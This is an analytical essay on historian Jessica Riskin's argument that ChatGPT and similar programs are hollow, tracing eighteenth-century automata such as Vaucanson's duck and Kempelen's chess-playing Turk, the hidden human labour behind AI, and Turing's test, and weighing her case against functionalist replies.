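# Jessica Riskin's historical critique of claims that machines think or understand

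## Who Jessica Riskin is and what the argument claims

Jessica Riskin is a historian of science at Stanford University who studies the long effort to build machines that look and act alive, and the ideas about life and mind that developed around them. In 2023 she applied that history to ChatGPT and concluded that the program presents the appearance of a person with no person inside. Her argument concerns what scientists since the seventeenth century have taken machines and living things to be, and which of those ideas the founders of AI inherited. It does not rest on a comparison with the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing figure of 1769 with a human player hidden inside, which writers on AI often cite.

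An *automaton* is a machine that moves itself, usually one built to look or act like a living thing, such as the mechanical roosters that crowed the hour on medieval church clocks. An *android* is an automaton in human form that performs a human function, such as playing a flute. Riskin explains in *You Are My Friend*, an essay on early talking machines, that the French physician and librarian Gabriel Naudé coined the word from Greek roots meaning "manlike". Robyn Arianrhod (2016), reviewing Riskin's book *The Restless Clock*, dates the coinage to 1625 and the first true android to around 1738. *Mechanism* is the doctrine that living things, or all of nature, work like machines and can be explained by their moving parts. A *large language model*, the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

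### From a mechanical duck to Lamarck

Riskin earned a bachelor's degree at Harvard in 1988 and a doctorate at Berkeley in 1995, then spent three years on the faculty at MIT before joining Stanford's history department in 2001. A profile from that autumn, Stanford News Service's *Jessica Riskin*, contains an early form of her later argument. Researchers in "artificial life" were then building robot insects and fish, hoping that new technology would close the gap between machines and living things. Riskin was surprised by how much these researchers had in common with eighteenth-century makers of automata. She said that people think the philosophical and ethical problems of such projects are brand new, when others have struggled with them for a very long time.

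According to the profile, Riskin had for years read extravagant accounts of how lifelike the old automata were, and suspected the writers of being flowery. Then she went to Europe to see the surviving machines and found them extraordinary. She said she studies the past to learn how the present came about, but that a historian must not let awareness of the present distort what she finds there. Her own writing on AI can fairly be held to that standard.

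Riskin's first book, *Science in the Age of Sensibility*, is about French science in the eighteenth century, whose practitioners thought observation and emotion were inseparable. The theme reappears in her 2023 argument that people recognise another mind through sympathy, never by testing it.

In two 2003 papers, Riskin turned to the machines themselves. *The Defecating Duck, Or, The Ambiguous Origins of Artificial Life* presents a mechanical duck by the French engineer Jacques Vaucanson, which seemed to eat and excrete, as the forerunner of modern attempts to simulate animal and intelligent processes. According to the abstract, "We remain in an age that it inaugurated." *Eighteenth-Century Wetware* compares the surge of interest in artificial life between the 1730s and the 1790s with the one that began in the second half of the twentieth century. Riskin calls her closing remarks on the similarity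 between the two periods "speculation", an apt caution because the similarity does not explain either period.

*Genesis Redux* (2007), a volume of seventeen essays that Riskin edited, carried the inquiry from antiquity to nanotechnology. Its general finding is that builders of artificial creatures rarely wanted to show that life is mere machinery. Most assumed a role for something nonmechanical, so a history of artificial life is also a history of theories of the soul. If that is right, the founders of AI, whom Riskin later accused of denying the existence of mind, broke with the older tradition more than they continued it.

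*The Restless Clock*, her history of the debate over whether living things are machines, followed in 2016, and her essay on ChatGPT, *A Sort of Buzzing Inside My Head*, appeared in *The New York Review of Books* in 2023. *The Power of Life*, published in 2026, is a biography of the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Riskin told Deborah Kalb (2026), in *Q&A with Jessica Riskin*, that her next book will be about the "great divorce" between the sciences and the humanities around the turn of the twentieth century. She already discusses that divorce in the ChatGPT essay, where she argues that scientists of Turing's day set their fields apart from the humanities by purging the sciences of any reference to mind or meaning.

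### Descartes and the clockwork world

In the first chapter of *The Restless Clock*, Riskin argues that "mechanical" did not yet mean lifeless, passive or rote in late medieval Europe. The Catholic Church was then the leading patron of automata. At Boxley Abbey in Kent, pilgrims visited a mechanical Christ that rolled its eyes, bit its lip and frowned or smiled at them. At Strasbourg, a mechanical pretzel-seller attached to the cathedral organ heckled the priest at Pentecost. In Riskin's account, people saw no opposition between matter and spirit in these figures and believed a machine could have both.

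Riskin wrote in a 2010 article, *Machines in the Garden*, that people have used lifelike machines to discuss consciousness since the middle of the seventeenth century, and that real machines, not only imagined ones, shaped that discussion from the start. A 2013 blog post, *Mechanical Beings in the Age of Descartes*, reprints the article's opening paragraphs.

René Descartes, the French philosopher and mathematician, kept the comparison between bodies and machines but changed what a machine was. In *Dilemmas of a Modern Machine-Man*, a working draft of the book's introduction, Riskin (2015) writes that Descartes "drained soul from matter." On his account, the natural world is bits of matter in motion. Each bit moves only when another bit moves it, and it has no tendency, desire or purpose of its own. This picture was attractive because it promised that anyone who knew the parts and their motions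 would understand nature completely, as a clockmaker understands a clock.

Descartes included the human body in the clockwork and exempted only the rational soul, which he considered immaterial and beyond the reach of his science. Riskin sees the two halves of this view as dependent on each other, because a world of passive parts that can be exhaustively explained requires a mind outside it to do the explaining. She finds the same two convictions in people today, who tend to believe both that they are organic machines and that no mechanical system could amount to their own personhood.

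The passive picture of nature also relied on something outside nature to explain purpose. If nothing in nature acts for a purpose, it is hard to explain why eyes are suited to seeing or wings to flying. Many natural philosophers of the period, most of them Protestants, attributed these purposes to God. This is the argument from design, which infers a divine engineer from the well-fitted parts of living things. In Riskin's account, then, the rule that a scientific explanation must not attribute will or agency to natural things had a theological basis, though it now seems like secular common sense.

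### Passive machines and restless clocks

Some thinkers would not accept a science that relied on a supernatural designer, and they put agency back into nature. Agency here has a modest meaning. PopMatters' *'The Restless Clock' Will Have You Pondering the Matter of Matter* quotes the book's definition of a thing with agency as one "whose activity originates inside itself rather than outside." Riskin took her title from the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who saw constant agitation in a clock where others saw parts pushing one another. He observed that the German word for the balance of a clock, *Unruhe*, also means disquiet, and he thought human bodies were like that, never perfectly at ease.

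Riskin's central contrast is between passive and active mechanism. Passive mechanism treats a living thing as an assembly of parts that outside forces push about, and whose design must come from outside it. Active mechanism treats it as a machine that senses, strives and makes itself. The second view is as materialist as the first. Julien Offray de La Mettrie, the French author of *Man a Machine*, held that every feature of the soul was a function of the bodily machinery, and he meant this to humble people by placing them back within nature.

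Charles Darwin took the fitness of parts from one tradition and the self-transformation of living forms from the other, and agonised over how to reconcile them. In Riskin's account, later neo-Darwinists removed the tension by keeping only the passive view, in which organisms undergo random variation and natural selection.

Steven Shapin, in the London Review of Books, thought the greatest contribution of Riskin's book was to ask what people in the past thought machines were when they compared themselves to clocks and pumps. Arianrhod admired its scholarship but complained that it gives the winning side too little credit. She pointed out that Newton's gravity can count as an inherent agency as much as anything in Leibniz, and that Riskin admits this only in a brief endnote. Arianrhod also doubted that mechanist physics was "predicated" on a supernatural source. Newton and others did use mechanism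 to support belief in a designer, but in her view the physics worked because Newton limited it to what people could measure and test.

The point about gravity is a good one, and Riskin makes the same comparison in the Lamarck book. Lamarck, the first to use the word "biology" in its modern sense, proposed a "power of life", a tendency of living matter to organise itself into ever more complex forms. In an excerpt published by the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, Riskin compares this power to gravity, electricity and magnetism. Physicists of the time accepted that inanimate matter had all sorts of tendencies, so why should living matter not have one of its own? Put this way, her complaint no longer depends on physics having treated matter as wholly passive, only on biologists having denied organisms the kind of tendency that physicists accepted in planets and magnets.

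Lamarck added a second kind of agency, the responsiveness of animals to their surroundings. He thought this was only a twitch in the simplest animals but became will in birds and mammals. By repeated acts of will, an animal altered its own body by tiny degrees, and its offspring could inherit the changes. Riskin told Kalb that while trying to finish *The Restless Clock*, she realised Lamarck should have been its hero. She also holds that his central principle, that organisms help shape their own evolution, is now returning to biology. She is taking a side in a live dispute, since by her own description evolutionary biologists are still "at daggers drawn" over the question of purpose.

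### Agency in living things and thought in machines

Riskin objects to a science that takes agency out of living things, without claiming that no machine could ever think. One could accept her objection and still expect a thinking machine some day, because the active mechanists she admires believed that suitably organised matter does think. Lamarck held that sensations and thoughts were no more miraculous than other natural things and must result from physical causes.

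The ChatGPT essay also leaves open the possibility that a machine could be intelligent. Riskin describes telling a group of undergraduates that there is no "I" in ChatGPT, and their asking how anyone could know. She writes that ruling the program out merely because it is a computer and not alive would be "just a dogmatic assertion, not a reasoned argument." She may be reporting the students' doubt, but she does not contest it. She adds that, unlike ChatGPT, a machine able to converse as Alan Turing, the English mathematician who helped found AI, imagined might give a compelling indication of intelligence.

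Lamarck drew a threshold between inanimate matter and the simplest organisms. He held that only living bodies had "individuality", a oneness in which all the parts take their purpose and character from one another, and that it was a mistake to reduce the living to the inorganic. A reader who accepts this threshold has a reason to doubt that an assembled machine could have a mind at all. Riskin is clearly sympathetic to Lamarck's view, but she bases her case against ChatGPT on how its makers' predecessors thought about minds, not on his threshold.

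Descartes had left human intelligence out of his clockwork picture. Riskin argues that in the later nineteenth and twentieth centuries, scientists dropped this exemption and kept the rest of the picture, so that they saw human beings too as passive devices "through and through". AI began in that intellectual climate.

### The argument in four steps

Riskin makes her case as a historian does, by narrative, and across several works. Set out in order, it comes to this:

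1. **Lifelike machines have long mixed real mechanism with staging.** Before pilgrims at Boxley could approach the mechanical Christ, they had to lift a small stone saint as a test of purity. A keeper secretly raised it with his foot for those who had given generously, and a hidden pin held it fast against those who had not. Vaucanson's duck likewise combined intricate clockwork with a faked digestion.

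2. **Ideas of mind and ideas of machine change together.** When machines seemed lively, a mechanical body could have a spirit. Once Descartes had made machinery passive, the mind had to go somewhere else. The view of people as machines and the view of them as more than machines arose together in the seventeenth century, and each has depended on the other since.

3. **The founders of AI defined intelligence by outward appearance.** Turing proposed in 1950 to judge a machine by whether a questioner could tell it from a human in conversation. Riskin thinks he and his contemporaries also assumed that there was no real mind beneath the appearance, in people any more than in machines. She calls this the "emptiness axiom".

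4. **The systems built on that basis are therefore hollow.** ChatGPT descends from methods that Turing sketched, and in Riskin's view it is what they were always going to produce, a complex system that looks like a person from outside and contains no personhood.

The first two steps are historical, and surviving machines, eyewitness accounts and the writings of philosophers provide evidence for or against them. The second, however, is a broad interpretation of three and a half centuries, which no single document could settle. The third is also historical, since anyone can check what Turing and his contemporaries wrote, but it has a philosophical element. A scientist might judge intelligence from the outside because no other method is available, without believing that there is nothing inside.

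Step four is a philosophical claim about what present-day programs are. Riskin infers it from the beliefs of the people who founded the line of engineering that led to these programs. For this inference to hold, she needs a further premise, that a method cannot produce a mind if its inventors did not take the mind into account.

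## What the old automata did, what they faked and who did the work

Eighteenth-century automata varied widely in how much was real mechanism and how much was staging. Jacques Vaucanson's flute-player did everything it appeared to do. His duck moved by clockwork but only appeared to digest food. Wolfgang von Kempelen's Turk, presented as a chess-playing machine, could not play chess. Kempelen also built a talking machine that used no trickery, but it worked badly.

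### Two musicians that really played

Vaucanson, the tenth child of a Grenoble glove maker, took courses in anatomy and medicine in Paris before deciding to rebuild living processes in machinery. After five years' work he showed his Flute-player at the Saint-Germain fair on 3 February 1738. It was a faun, half man and half goat, copied from a statue in the Tuileries Gardens, and it played twelve tunes. As Riskin recounts, the figure blew air into a real flute and fingered it with soft, leather-skinned fingers. Sceptical visitors assumed it was like the figures on musical clocks, which had long gone through the motions while a mechanism elsewhere made the sound. Visitors could reportedly bring a flute of their own, and the figure would play that one too.

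Weights drove two sets of gears inside the machine. The lower set turned an axle whose cranks pumped three sets of bellows, which fed air to three windpipes at different pressures. The upper set turned a cylinder fitted with cams, projections that push against a lever as they come round. The levers moved the fingers, windpipe, tongue and lips, so the placing of the cams determined the tune. Vaucanson used a human performance to mark out the measures. He had a flautist play while a second person beat time with a sharp stylus on the rotating cylinder.

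Vaucanson hid none of this and explained the mechanism to his audiences, in groups of ten or fifteen, before setting the figure to play. About 75 people a day paid three livres each, roughly a week's wages for a Parisian worker, to see it. His memoir on the design, which he read to the Paris Academy of Sciences, contains the first known experimental and theoretical study of the acoustics of the flute.

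The following winter Vaucanson added the Piper, a life-size shepherd that played twenty dance tunes on a pipe held in its left hand and beat a drum with its right. The pipe had only three holes, so the player had to produce most of the notes by varying breath and tongue. Vaucanson found that the blowing pressure a note needed depended on the note before it, though he had assumed that each note needed one finger position and one pressure. A D required more pressure after an E than after a C, and he had to provide twice as many pressures as there were notes. Human pipers made this adjustment without knowing it. Hermann von Helmholtz explained the physics, which involves the overtones of the preceding note, in the 1860s.

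The Piper is the best evidence for Riskin's view that the automata were experiments as well as entertainments. Vaucanson began with a wrong belief about how people play the pipe and corrected it by trying to copy the process. Building a music box with a decorative shepherd on top would have taught him nothing about pipers, though it would have sounded as pleasant.

### The duck's digestion

Vaucanson exhibited the Duck alongside the musicians. A cylinder worked about thirty levers connected to the Duck's skeleton, and each wing had more than 400 pieces. The Duck drank, stretched its neck and flapped its wings, but people came to see it swallow grain and, after a pause, expel what looked like droppings. Vaucanson claimed that the grain dissolved in the stomach, as it does in a living bird.

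In 1755 a critic dismissed the Duck in print as a coffee grinder, implying that the grain at least passed through the machine. But in 1783, a year after Vaucanson's death, a careful observer noticed that the food never got beyond the neck. According to Stanford University's profile of Riskin, it stayed in a container at the base of the throat, while a second container at the rear, filled before the show, released artificial excrement. The pause between swallowing and excreting was in any case too short for anything to dissolve.

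Vaucanson faked digestion because clockwork could not reproduce it. Cams and levers can copy the motion of a wing, but digestion is chemical, and Vaucanson had no chemical process that could reproduce it. Nobody else did for a long time either. The American Physical Society credits a Belgian artist, Wim Delvoye, with realising Vaucanson's idea in 2006, in an apparatus that digests food by mechanical and chemical means.

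Riskin thinks the Duck's "mixed career" set the pattern for the whole later history of artificial life. A single machine is weak evidence for so large a claim. But the case does show that exposing a fraud in one part of a machine does not discredit the rest, since the Duck's wings were as good after the 1783 exposure as before.

### The chess player and the talking machine

Kempelen, a Hungarian engineer at the court in Vienna, built the Turk in 1769 to amuse the Empress Maria Theresa. Audiences saw a life-size figure in Turkish dress seated behind a cabinet with a chessboard on top. The exhibitor opened the cabinet's doors one at a time to show machinery and apparently empty space, then closed them and invited a challenger to play. The figure turned its head, reached out an arm to move its pieces, and usually won.

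A strong human player sat inside the Turk. The player shifted position on a sliding seat as the doors opened and closed, followed the game from below using magnets under the board, and worked the arm with levers. The head and arm were mechanical, but the player chose every move. In *Frolicsome Engines*, Riskin (2016) describes a succession of such players during the Turk's career in Europe and America, which lasted until a fire destroyed it in 1854. It reportedly beat Napoleon and Charles Babbage, the English designer of calculating engines.

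Kempelen came close to confessing when he said that his main achievement had been to create an illusion. His friend Karl Gottlieb von Windisch, who published letters about the machine, distinguished the power that moved the figure, which spectators could see, from the power that directed it, which they could not. The deception lay in making spectators think that the machinery that moved the arm also decided where it should go.

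IEEE Spectrum's history of AI calls Kempelen a "huckster", which describes his work on the Turk better than it describes him. He spent some twenty years trying to make a machine speak, and in 1791 he published a full description of how he had done it. His speaking machine had no one hidden inside. It had bellows for lungs, an ivory glottis, a leather vocal tract with a hinged tongue, and a rubber mouth. Two small pipes served as nostrils, and levers produced sounds such as S and R.

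Kempelen's machine could say "Mama", "Papa" and a few phrases, among them "come with me to Paris", in a childish and indistinct voice. His supporters conceded these limits and presented it less as a speaking machine than as proof that someone could build one. But like the Piper, it led to a finding. Kempelen first tried to make each sound of a word separately and failed, because successive sounds shape one another. Listening to the machine's blurred speech, he also noticed how much listeners rely on context to understand what they hear.

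The same engineer built both the Turk, a brilliant fake, and a genuine but feeble speaking machine. Someone judging by performance alone would have ranked the Turk far higher, but only from the speaking machine did people learn anything about the ability being imitated.

### Why people paid to see a trick

Riskin writes that the Turk's audiences "no doubt knew it was a hoax". She thinks the show fascinated them anyway because it dramatised the questions of whether a machine could reason and whether the human mind might be a kind of machine.

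This claim relies heavily on its "no doubt." Plenty of evidence shows that some people were suspicious. Joseph Racknitz published a pamphlet in 1789 trying to reveal the Turk's secret, and Edgar Allan Poe was still arguing that it was a fraud in 1836. But people who write exposés are not typical spectators, and the fact that they wrote them suggests they thought some people were still fooled. We can no longer find out how many spectators came to think about mechanism and how many came to see a doll beat a general at chess.

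The talking heads better support her reading. In 1778 a French abbé named Mical presented to the Paris Academy a pair of heads that exchanged compliments about Louis XVI. The heads mumbled and swallowed letters. The academicians called their enunciation "very imperfect" but approved them because Mical had imitated the natural organs of the voice. The academicians cared more about how the heads worked than about how well they talked.

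Interest then collapsed as the machines got better. By 1828 Robert Willis, a Cambridge professor, was arguing that vowels were a matter of acoustics and could be produced without copying the throat. When Joseph Faber, a German immigrant to America, exhibited a much more elaborate talking head in New York in 1844, with seventeen keys that let him play it like a piano, hardly anyone cared. Poor salesmanship cannot be the whole explanation, since the showman P. T. Barnum took the machine to London and failed with it too. If people had come only to marvel, Faber should have drawn larger crowds than Kempelen. Riskin's explanation is that for a few decades philosophers and paying audiences had thought speech might be a bodily function that could bridge Descartes's divide between mind and body, and that talking heads became mere curiosities once people stopped thinking so.

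Other historians emphasise different aspects of the automata. Simon Schaffer's *Enlightened Automata* (1999) connects them with power and labour, because they showed the elites who admired them how a disciplined workforce might run. Adelheid Voskuhl's *Androids in the Enlightenment* (2013) concentrates on two mechanical women who played keyboard instruments and dulcimer. One of them, the Musician built by the Swiss Jaquet-Droz family in the 1770s, still performs in Neuchâtel and seems to sigh with emotion as she plays. Voskuhl argues that such gestures reproduced the feeling that polite society expected musicians to display, and that the fear of people turning into machines belongs mostly to the later industrial age.

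These readings are partly compatible with Riskin's, since a flute-playing automaton could interest a physiologist and a factory owner for different reasons. Voskuhl's is the hardest to reconcile with hers, because Voskuhl warns against finding a grand question about mind and matter in every automaton. E. R. Truitt, introducing a recent group of essays on the long history of AI, acknowledges both that the field has old links with deception and that people have used automata to test the limits of humanity.

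### Silk workers and the ranking of labour

Schaffer's emphasis on labour suits Vaucanson's later career particularly well. In 1741 the French crown made him an inspector of silk manufactures, and his reforms of the trade set off a revolt among the silk workers of Lyon in 1744. The workers kept protesting, and the king relented after a year, according to APS. Vaucanson turned to machinery, and by 1747 he had an automatic loom for patterned silk. According to a boastful notice from those years, an ox or an ass could use it to make finer cloth than the best silk workers. The loom failed commercially, but Joseph-Marie Jacquard succeeded with a similar idea about fifty years later.

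The boast about the ass concerns how weaving ranked as a skill, as well as the price of cloth. Educated people of the period already ranked manual work by the intelligence it seemed to demand. The *Encyclopédie*, the French reference work that Denis Diderot edited with Jean d'Alembert, reserved the word "artisan" for workers in the mechanical arts that needed the least intelligence. It called a good shoemaker an artisan and a skilled watchmaker an artist. Weaving a complicated pattern had required trained people who could follow a design without error. Once a cylinder could do it, the task began to look as if it had never needed intelligence.

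Riskin writes that the designers of automatic looms took automata and automatic musical instruments as their model, and that Babbage in turn took the loom as his. She warns against calling this programming, a concept that did not exist until the twentieth century. The division of labour motivated these inventors, and she describes their machines as "intended primarily to separate mindless from intelligent forms of work." This separation was not neutral, because whoever made it also decided whose work was worth paying for.

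### Hidden labour in today's AI

In 2005 Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where businesses could pay people a few cents per task to do small jobs that computers did badly, such as captioning images or transcribing audio. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called it "artificial artificial intelligence", according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). IEEE Spectrum compares the platform to Kempelen's cabinet because the design of both hid human labour. The platform identified workers to their employers by number instead of name.

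The comparison comes from these writers and from Amazon. Riskin's essay on ChatGPT in The New York Review of Books doesn't mention the Turk or the people who label data.

The linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the AI industry, sets out the labour argument at length in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She cites an estimate that about 80% of the effort in building a machine-learning product goes into work on data. Mechanical Turk workers labelled the pictures in ImageNet, a collection that helped to launch the current approach to AI. Engineers writing about the platform in 2010 welcomed the chance to treat "human computation as a function call", meaning that a programmer could summon a person in the same way as a piece of software. Chatbots need further human work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers use the ratings to adjust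 the model's internal settings.

Arvind Dilawar (2020), in *The Very Human Labor That Powers Artificial Intelligence*, reported that workers on Mechanical Turk earned an estimated average of $2 an hour. They counted as independent contractors and had no right to a minimum wage. The Social Science Research Council gives a similar figure for "ghost work", a term that Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri coined for the undervalued human labour behind automated websites and apps. Lilly Irani's *Turkopticon*, a history of the workers' organising, quotes Sherry Stanley of West Virginia, who told technology companies and universities that they probably hired "workers like me to clean, organize, or make data to train algorithms."

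All this justifies the comparison as a complaint about credit and wages, but the comparison mostly fails as an account of how the machines work. The Turk could not play without its hidden player, who chose every move during the game. Annotators label photographs or rate answers before users get the finished model, which then responds without them, even to questions they never saw. In Windisch's terms, the power that directs a chatbot's reply is in the machine, although human work went into forming it.

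Among the old automata, the Flute-player is a closer match for a language model, because people did their part before the performance. A flautist played while an assistant marked the beat on the cylinder, and the machine then performed without either of them. Nobody concluded that a man was secretly playing the flute. The comparison is limited, because the cylinder could only repeat its tunes, while a language model produces replies to questions that no one has asked before.

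Some products resemble the Turk. Bender lists several that companies presented as automatic while people monitored or ran them: self-driving cars in the United States that workers in Mexico operated remotely when needed, an Amazon checkout system that workers in India handled, and supposed AI software engineering done by human engineers, also in India. In these cases a person was directing the system while it was in use, and customers who believed in the machine made the same mistake as the Turk's opponents. Whether a system belongs in this group depends on the facts about that system. The general claim that "AI is always people", which Bender quotes from her earlier book with Alex Hanna, blurs the difference between helping to make a tool and operating it.

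On 30 September 2026, Amazon closed Mechanical Turk, a platform that more than 500,000 people had once signed up for. Amazon gave no specific reason, TechRepublic reported in *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026), but AI systems had by then taken over some of the simple data tasks that the platform once gave to people. Amazon Mechanical Turk's closure notice, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), tells customers of two other Amazon services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Amazon Augmented AI, that they can no longer send labelling or review jobs to this workforce. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Krystal Kauffman (2026) argues that Amazon built a business on exploiting workers and walked away when the model stopped serving it.

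AI companies increasingly want human judgement from highly skilled workers. Mercor, a start-up that supplies them with doctors, lawyers, physicists and software engineers to annotate data, was valued at $10 billion by late 2025 and had annualised revenue of $500 million. The *Encyclopédie* would have ranked these occupations well above shoemaking, but their members now annotate data by the task as gig workers, as people on Mechanical Turk did for a few cents.

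## Why Riskin says ChatGPT is hollow

Turing's 1950 test is a game in which an examiner exchanges messages with a machine and a human, both out of sight and both trying to pass as the human. Turing predicted that by the end of the century an average examiner would have no more than a 70% chance of picking correctly after five minutes. His paper also includes fragments of invented conversation with such a machine, and Riskin begins her case against ChatGPT with them.

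### Turing's questions, put to ChatGPT

Riskin typed Turing's questions into ChatGPT and compared its replies with the ones he had made up. The appendix to her essay in The New York Review of Books reprints ChatGPT replies dated 17 April 2023.

Turing's examiner first asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a railway bridge near Edinburgh. The imaginary machine declines, saying it never could write poetry. ChatGPT produced 28 lines of bad verse, twice the length of a sonnet. The examiner then asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. Turing's machine takes thirty seconds and gives a total that is 100 too low, while ChatGPT gave the correct answer instantly. Finally, the examiner sets a chess problem in which the machine has a king and rook against a bare king and can mate in one move. Turing's machine finds the move in fifteen seconds. ChatGPT made a rook move that did not even give check, announced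 checkmate, and became incoherent when Riskin objected.

The literary questions mattered most to Riskin. When Turing's imagined machine is asked whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in Shakespeare's line, it replies that the change wouldn't scan, and that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day either. When the examiner brings up Mr. Pickwick and Christmas, it responds as if the question were a joke. ChatGPT twice answered "Certainly!" and rewrote the sonnet as asked. It also said that Mr. Pickwick has no particular connection with Christmas, although Christmas is a prominent theme of *The Pickwick Papers*. Riskin compares such answers to "phony books in a stage set", which are convincing until someone looks closely.

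One chatbot made these blunders in the spring of 2023, and they are now out of date. Riskin herself sets the chess aside, because chess programs had existed for decades. She is interested in the manner of the replies. Turing's machine seems to be somebody, whereas ChatGPT's answers read to her as if a committee had compiled them.

This was hardly a fair experiment. It compared ChatGPT with a fictional character whose witty lines Turing had written, as Riskin acknowledges, and plenty of real people would also lose to that character. ChatGPT's makers had trained it to be an obliging assistant, which is why it said things like "Certainly!" The scoring was also lopsided, since Riskin counted ChatGPT's correct sum as unlike a person and its wrong chess move as a glitch. To justify this, she notes that Turing thought an intelligent machine would have to be fallible, and she proposes judging a machine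 by the quality of its mistakes, which are intelligent only if they reflect thought or interpretation. But we would have to know whether the program thinks before we could classify its mistakes this way. The trial therefore illustrates her conclusion vividly but gives little independent support for it.

### The emptiness axiom

Her main argument is about Turing's science. She finds his paper "fundamentally and strangely at odds with itself", because the machine in its dialogues has a personality but his method for building the machine has no place for one.

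Turing wanted to start with an "unorganised machine" of connected, neuron-like parts, something like a child's mind. A "pleasure" signal would fix the current arrangement and a "pain" signal would disrupt it, so training would gradually organise the machine. Between signals, the machine would try out arrangements at random or by a fixed rule. Riskin objects that such a search is never reflective, unlike a person's search for the right word.

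In January 1952 Turing discussed these ideas on the BBC with the mathematician Max Newman, his former teacher, and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Braithwaite thought a machine would need "springs of action", something like appetites or interests, to notice what mattered around it. Turing thought random trial and correction would be enough. He said the machine would have to appear to have free will, but that this appearance could come from a roulette wheel, a supply of radium or the observer's ignorance. He believed that people would stop thinking a machine or a person intelligent if they knew all the rules behind its behaviour. Newman compared thought to the mosaics of Ravenna, which up close are only coloured stones and cement. When pressed to say what thinking was, Turing could only describe "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head", the phrase from which Riskin took her title.

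Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, called "real" intelligence a myth, like the belief in real magic that a child forms from watching conjuring tricks. In the same period the psychologist B. F. Skinner was eliminating words such as "mind" and "will" from psychology.

Riskin then finds the same assumption among critics of AI. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, argued that thinking is a bodily engagement with the world. In the 1980s researchers responded by building robots that moved about and sensed their surroundings. Rodney Brooks's robot Herbert wandered through offices at MIT collecting empty soda cans. Yet Herbert ran on separate behaviour modules, none of which contained the overall plan, and Brooks too said that intelligence was "in the eye of the observer."

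John Searle, Dreyfus's colleague, imagined himself locked in a room, receiving notes in Chinese and following English instructions for composing replies. People outside would think someone in the room understood Chinese, even though no one did. He concluded that a computer could likewise produce suitable text without understanding it. Riskin thinks Searle ended up in the same position as Turing, even though he seems like her natural ally. Searle held that consciousness emerges from the brain's neurons and cannot cause anything at their level. He therefore advised cognitive scientists to say only that a driver's tiny eye movements steady an image, not that the driver makes them in order to steady it. The Victorian naturalist T. H. Huxley had likewise compared consciousness to the whistle on a locomotive.

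Riskin attributes the emptiness axiom to all these men. In her view, ChatGPT still depends on its audience not knowing what goes on inside it, as Turing's planned machine would have.

But the label covers different beliefs. Ashby denied that real intelligence existed. Turing, even on Riskin's telling, allowed that it might exist in private experience, where science could not reach it, and he did not deny that something went on in his head when he reported a buzzing there. Searle believed that consciousness existed and that brain chemistry produced it. He gave it no causal role among the neurons, but it could still be real without one.

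Other accounts of the period stress the founders' hopes. PRINT's *Is Artificial Intelligence Truly Artificial?* quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, recalling that neuroscientists had concluded the brain was computational, and that computer scientists therefore expected to build "real thinking machines". Someone who expects this believes that a mind is a kind of computation, not that there are no minds. Riskin would answer that reducing a mind to mindless parts abolishes it. She needs that premise but does not argue for it, and the same reasoning fails for water, which still exists even though chemists reduced it to hydrogen and oxygen.

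### From the founders' beliefs to the machine

Even if every founder of AI had agreed with Ashby, it would not follow that what their successors built is empty. People bred dogs for thousands of years with mistaken ideas about heredity, and those mistakes did not make the dogs worse. Vaucanson had a false theory of how pipers blow when he built his mechanical Piper, and he learned from the machine that he was wrong.

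Her argument is stronger if we read it as a claim about evidence. Turing's game rewards a machine for seeming human to an examiner, and the training of a language model rewards text that resembles what people have written. Once engineers select for this resemblance, it stops being good evidence that a machine thinks or understands, just as fine engraving does not show that a banknote is genuine if we know a forger printed it. On this reading, the founders' beliefs matter because they explain why the field pursued only the outward signs of mind. This is the best defence of Riskin, and I think it largely succeeds.

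Riskin's argument removes the usual reason for believing in a person behind the words, but it does not show that nobody is there. She nonetheless writes flatly that these programs are "not intelligent."

Riskin denies that organisms were ever passive material for natural selection to work on. This gives her an answer, which most critics of AI lack, to the objection that natural selection also rewards only what organisms do and yet produced minds.

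She made the same point in March 2026 on *Mindscape*, the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast. The theologian William Paley had argued that anyone who kicks a watch on a heath will infer a watchmaker. Riskin asked what we would infer if the watch "yelped and scuttled away". She thinks living things are like that second watch, active on their own from the start. If she is right, training a chatbot differs importantly from evolution, since a chatbot begins with nothing like Braithwaite's springs of action. The difference is smaller if the neo-Darwinists are right, so her verdict on ChatGPT depends partly on an unresolved argument in biology.

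### "Maybe that's all I do too"

One of the undergraduates wondered whether he was any different from ChatGPT, since perhaps he too just derived patterns from his experiences and repeated them in a slightly different form. Riskin replied that there is no "I" in ChatGPT. She told him, almost before she could think, that he was in there, thinking and responding.

His worry can also support the opposite conclusion, since he is someone, and if he does work by deriving patterns, then deriving patterns is compatible with being someone. Functionalists argue roughly this way. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in taking in information, connecting it and guiding behaviour, regardless of what it is made of. Agüera y Arcas applies this outlook to language models in *What is Intelligence?*, and PRINT's extracts include his account of how predicting one word after another,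 each building on the last, can produce a whole paragraph. In an interview with Crockett (2025), in *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, he discussed how these models keep surprising scientists. A functionalist can accept everything Riskin says about mindless parts and reply that brains have mindless parts too.

Riskin told Carroll that people in the eighteenth century modelled living beings on harpsichords, clavichords and cellos, as people now model them on computers. People in each period draw on the machines around them, so the comparison between brains and computers may partly reflect fashion. But some comparisons of this kind turn out to be correct, such as describing the heart as a pump.

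Riskin can consistently call the appearance of a mind an illusion in machines and real in people, just as a wax apple can look identical to a real one, but she has to identify some further difference between machines and people. Each of us knows one mind from the inside and can reason that other people, with similar bodies and childhoods, have minds too. Riskin cannot rely heavily on that reasoning, since she concedes that excluding ChatGPT merely for not being alive would be dogmatic. Her remaining grounds are the program's history, which weakens the evidence that it has a mind but doesn't show that it lacks one, and her view of what happens when two minds meet.

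### Sympathy and projection

Riskin's alternative to a test is "a reciprocal engagement, a latching of minds". This matches ordinary life, where people don't test their friends before deciding that they can think.

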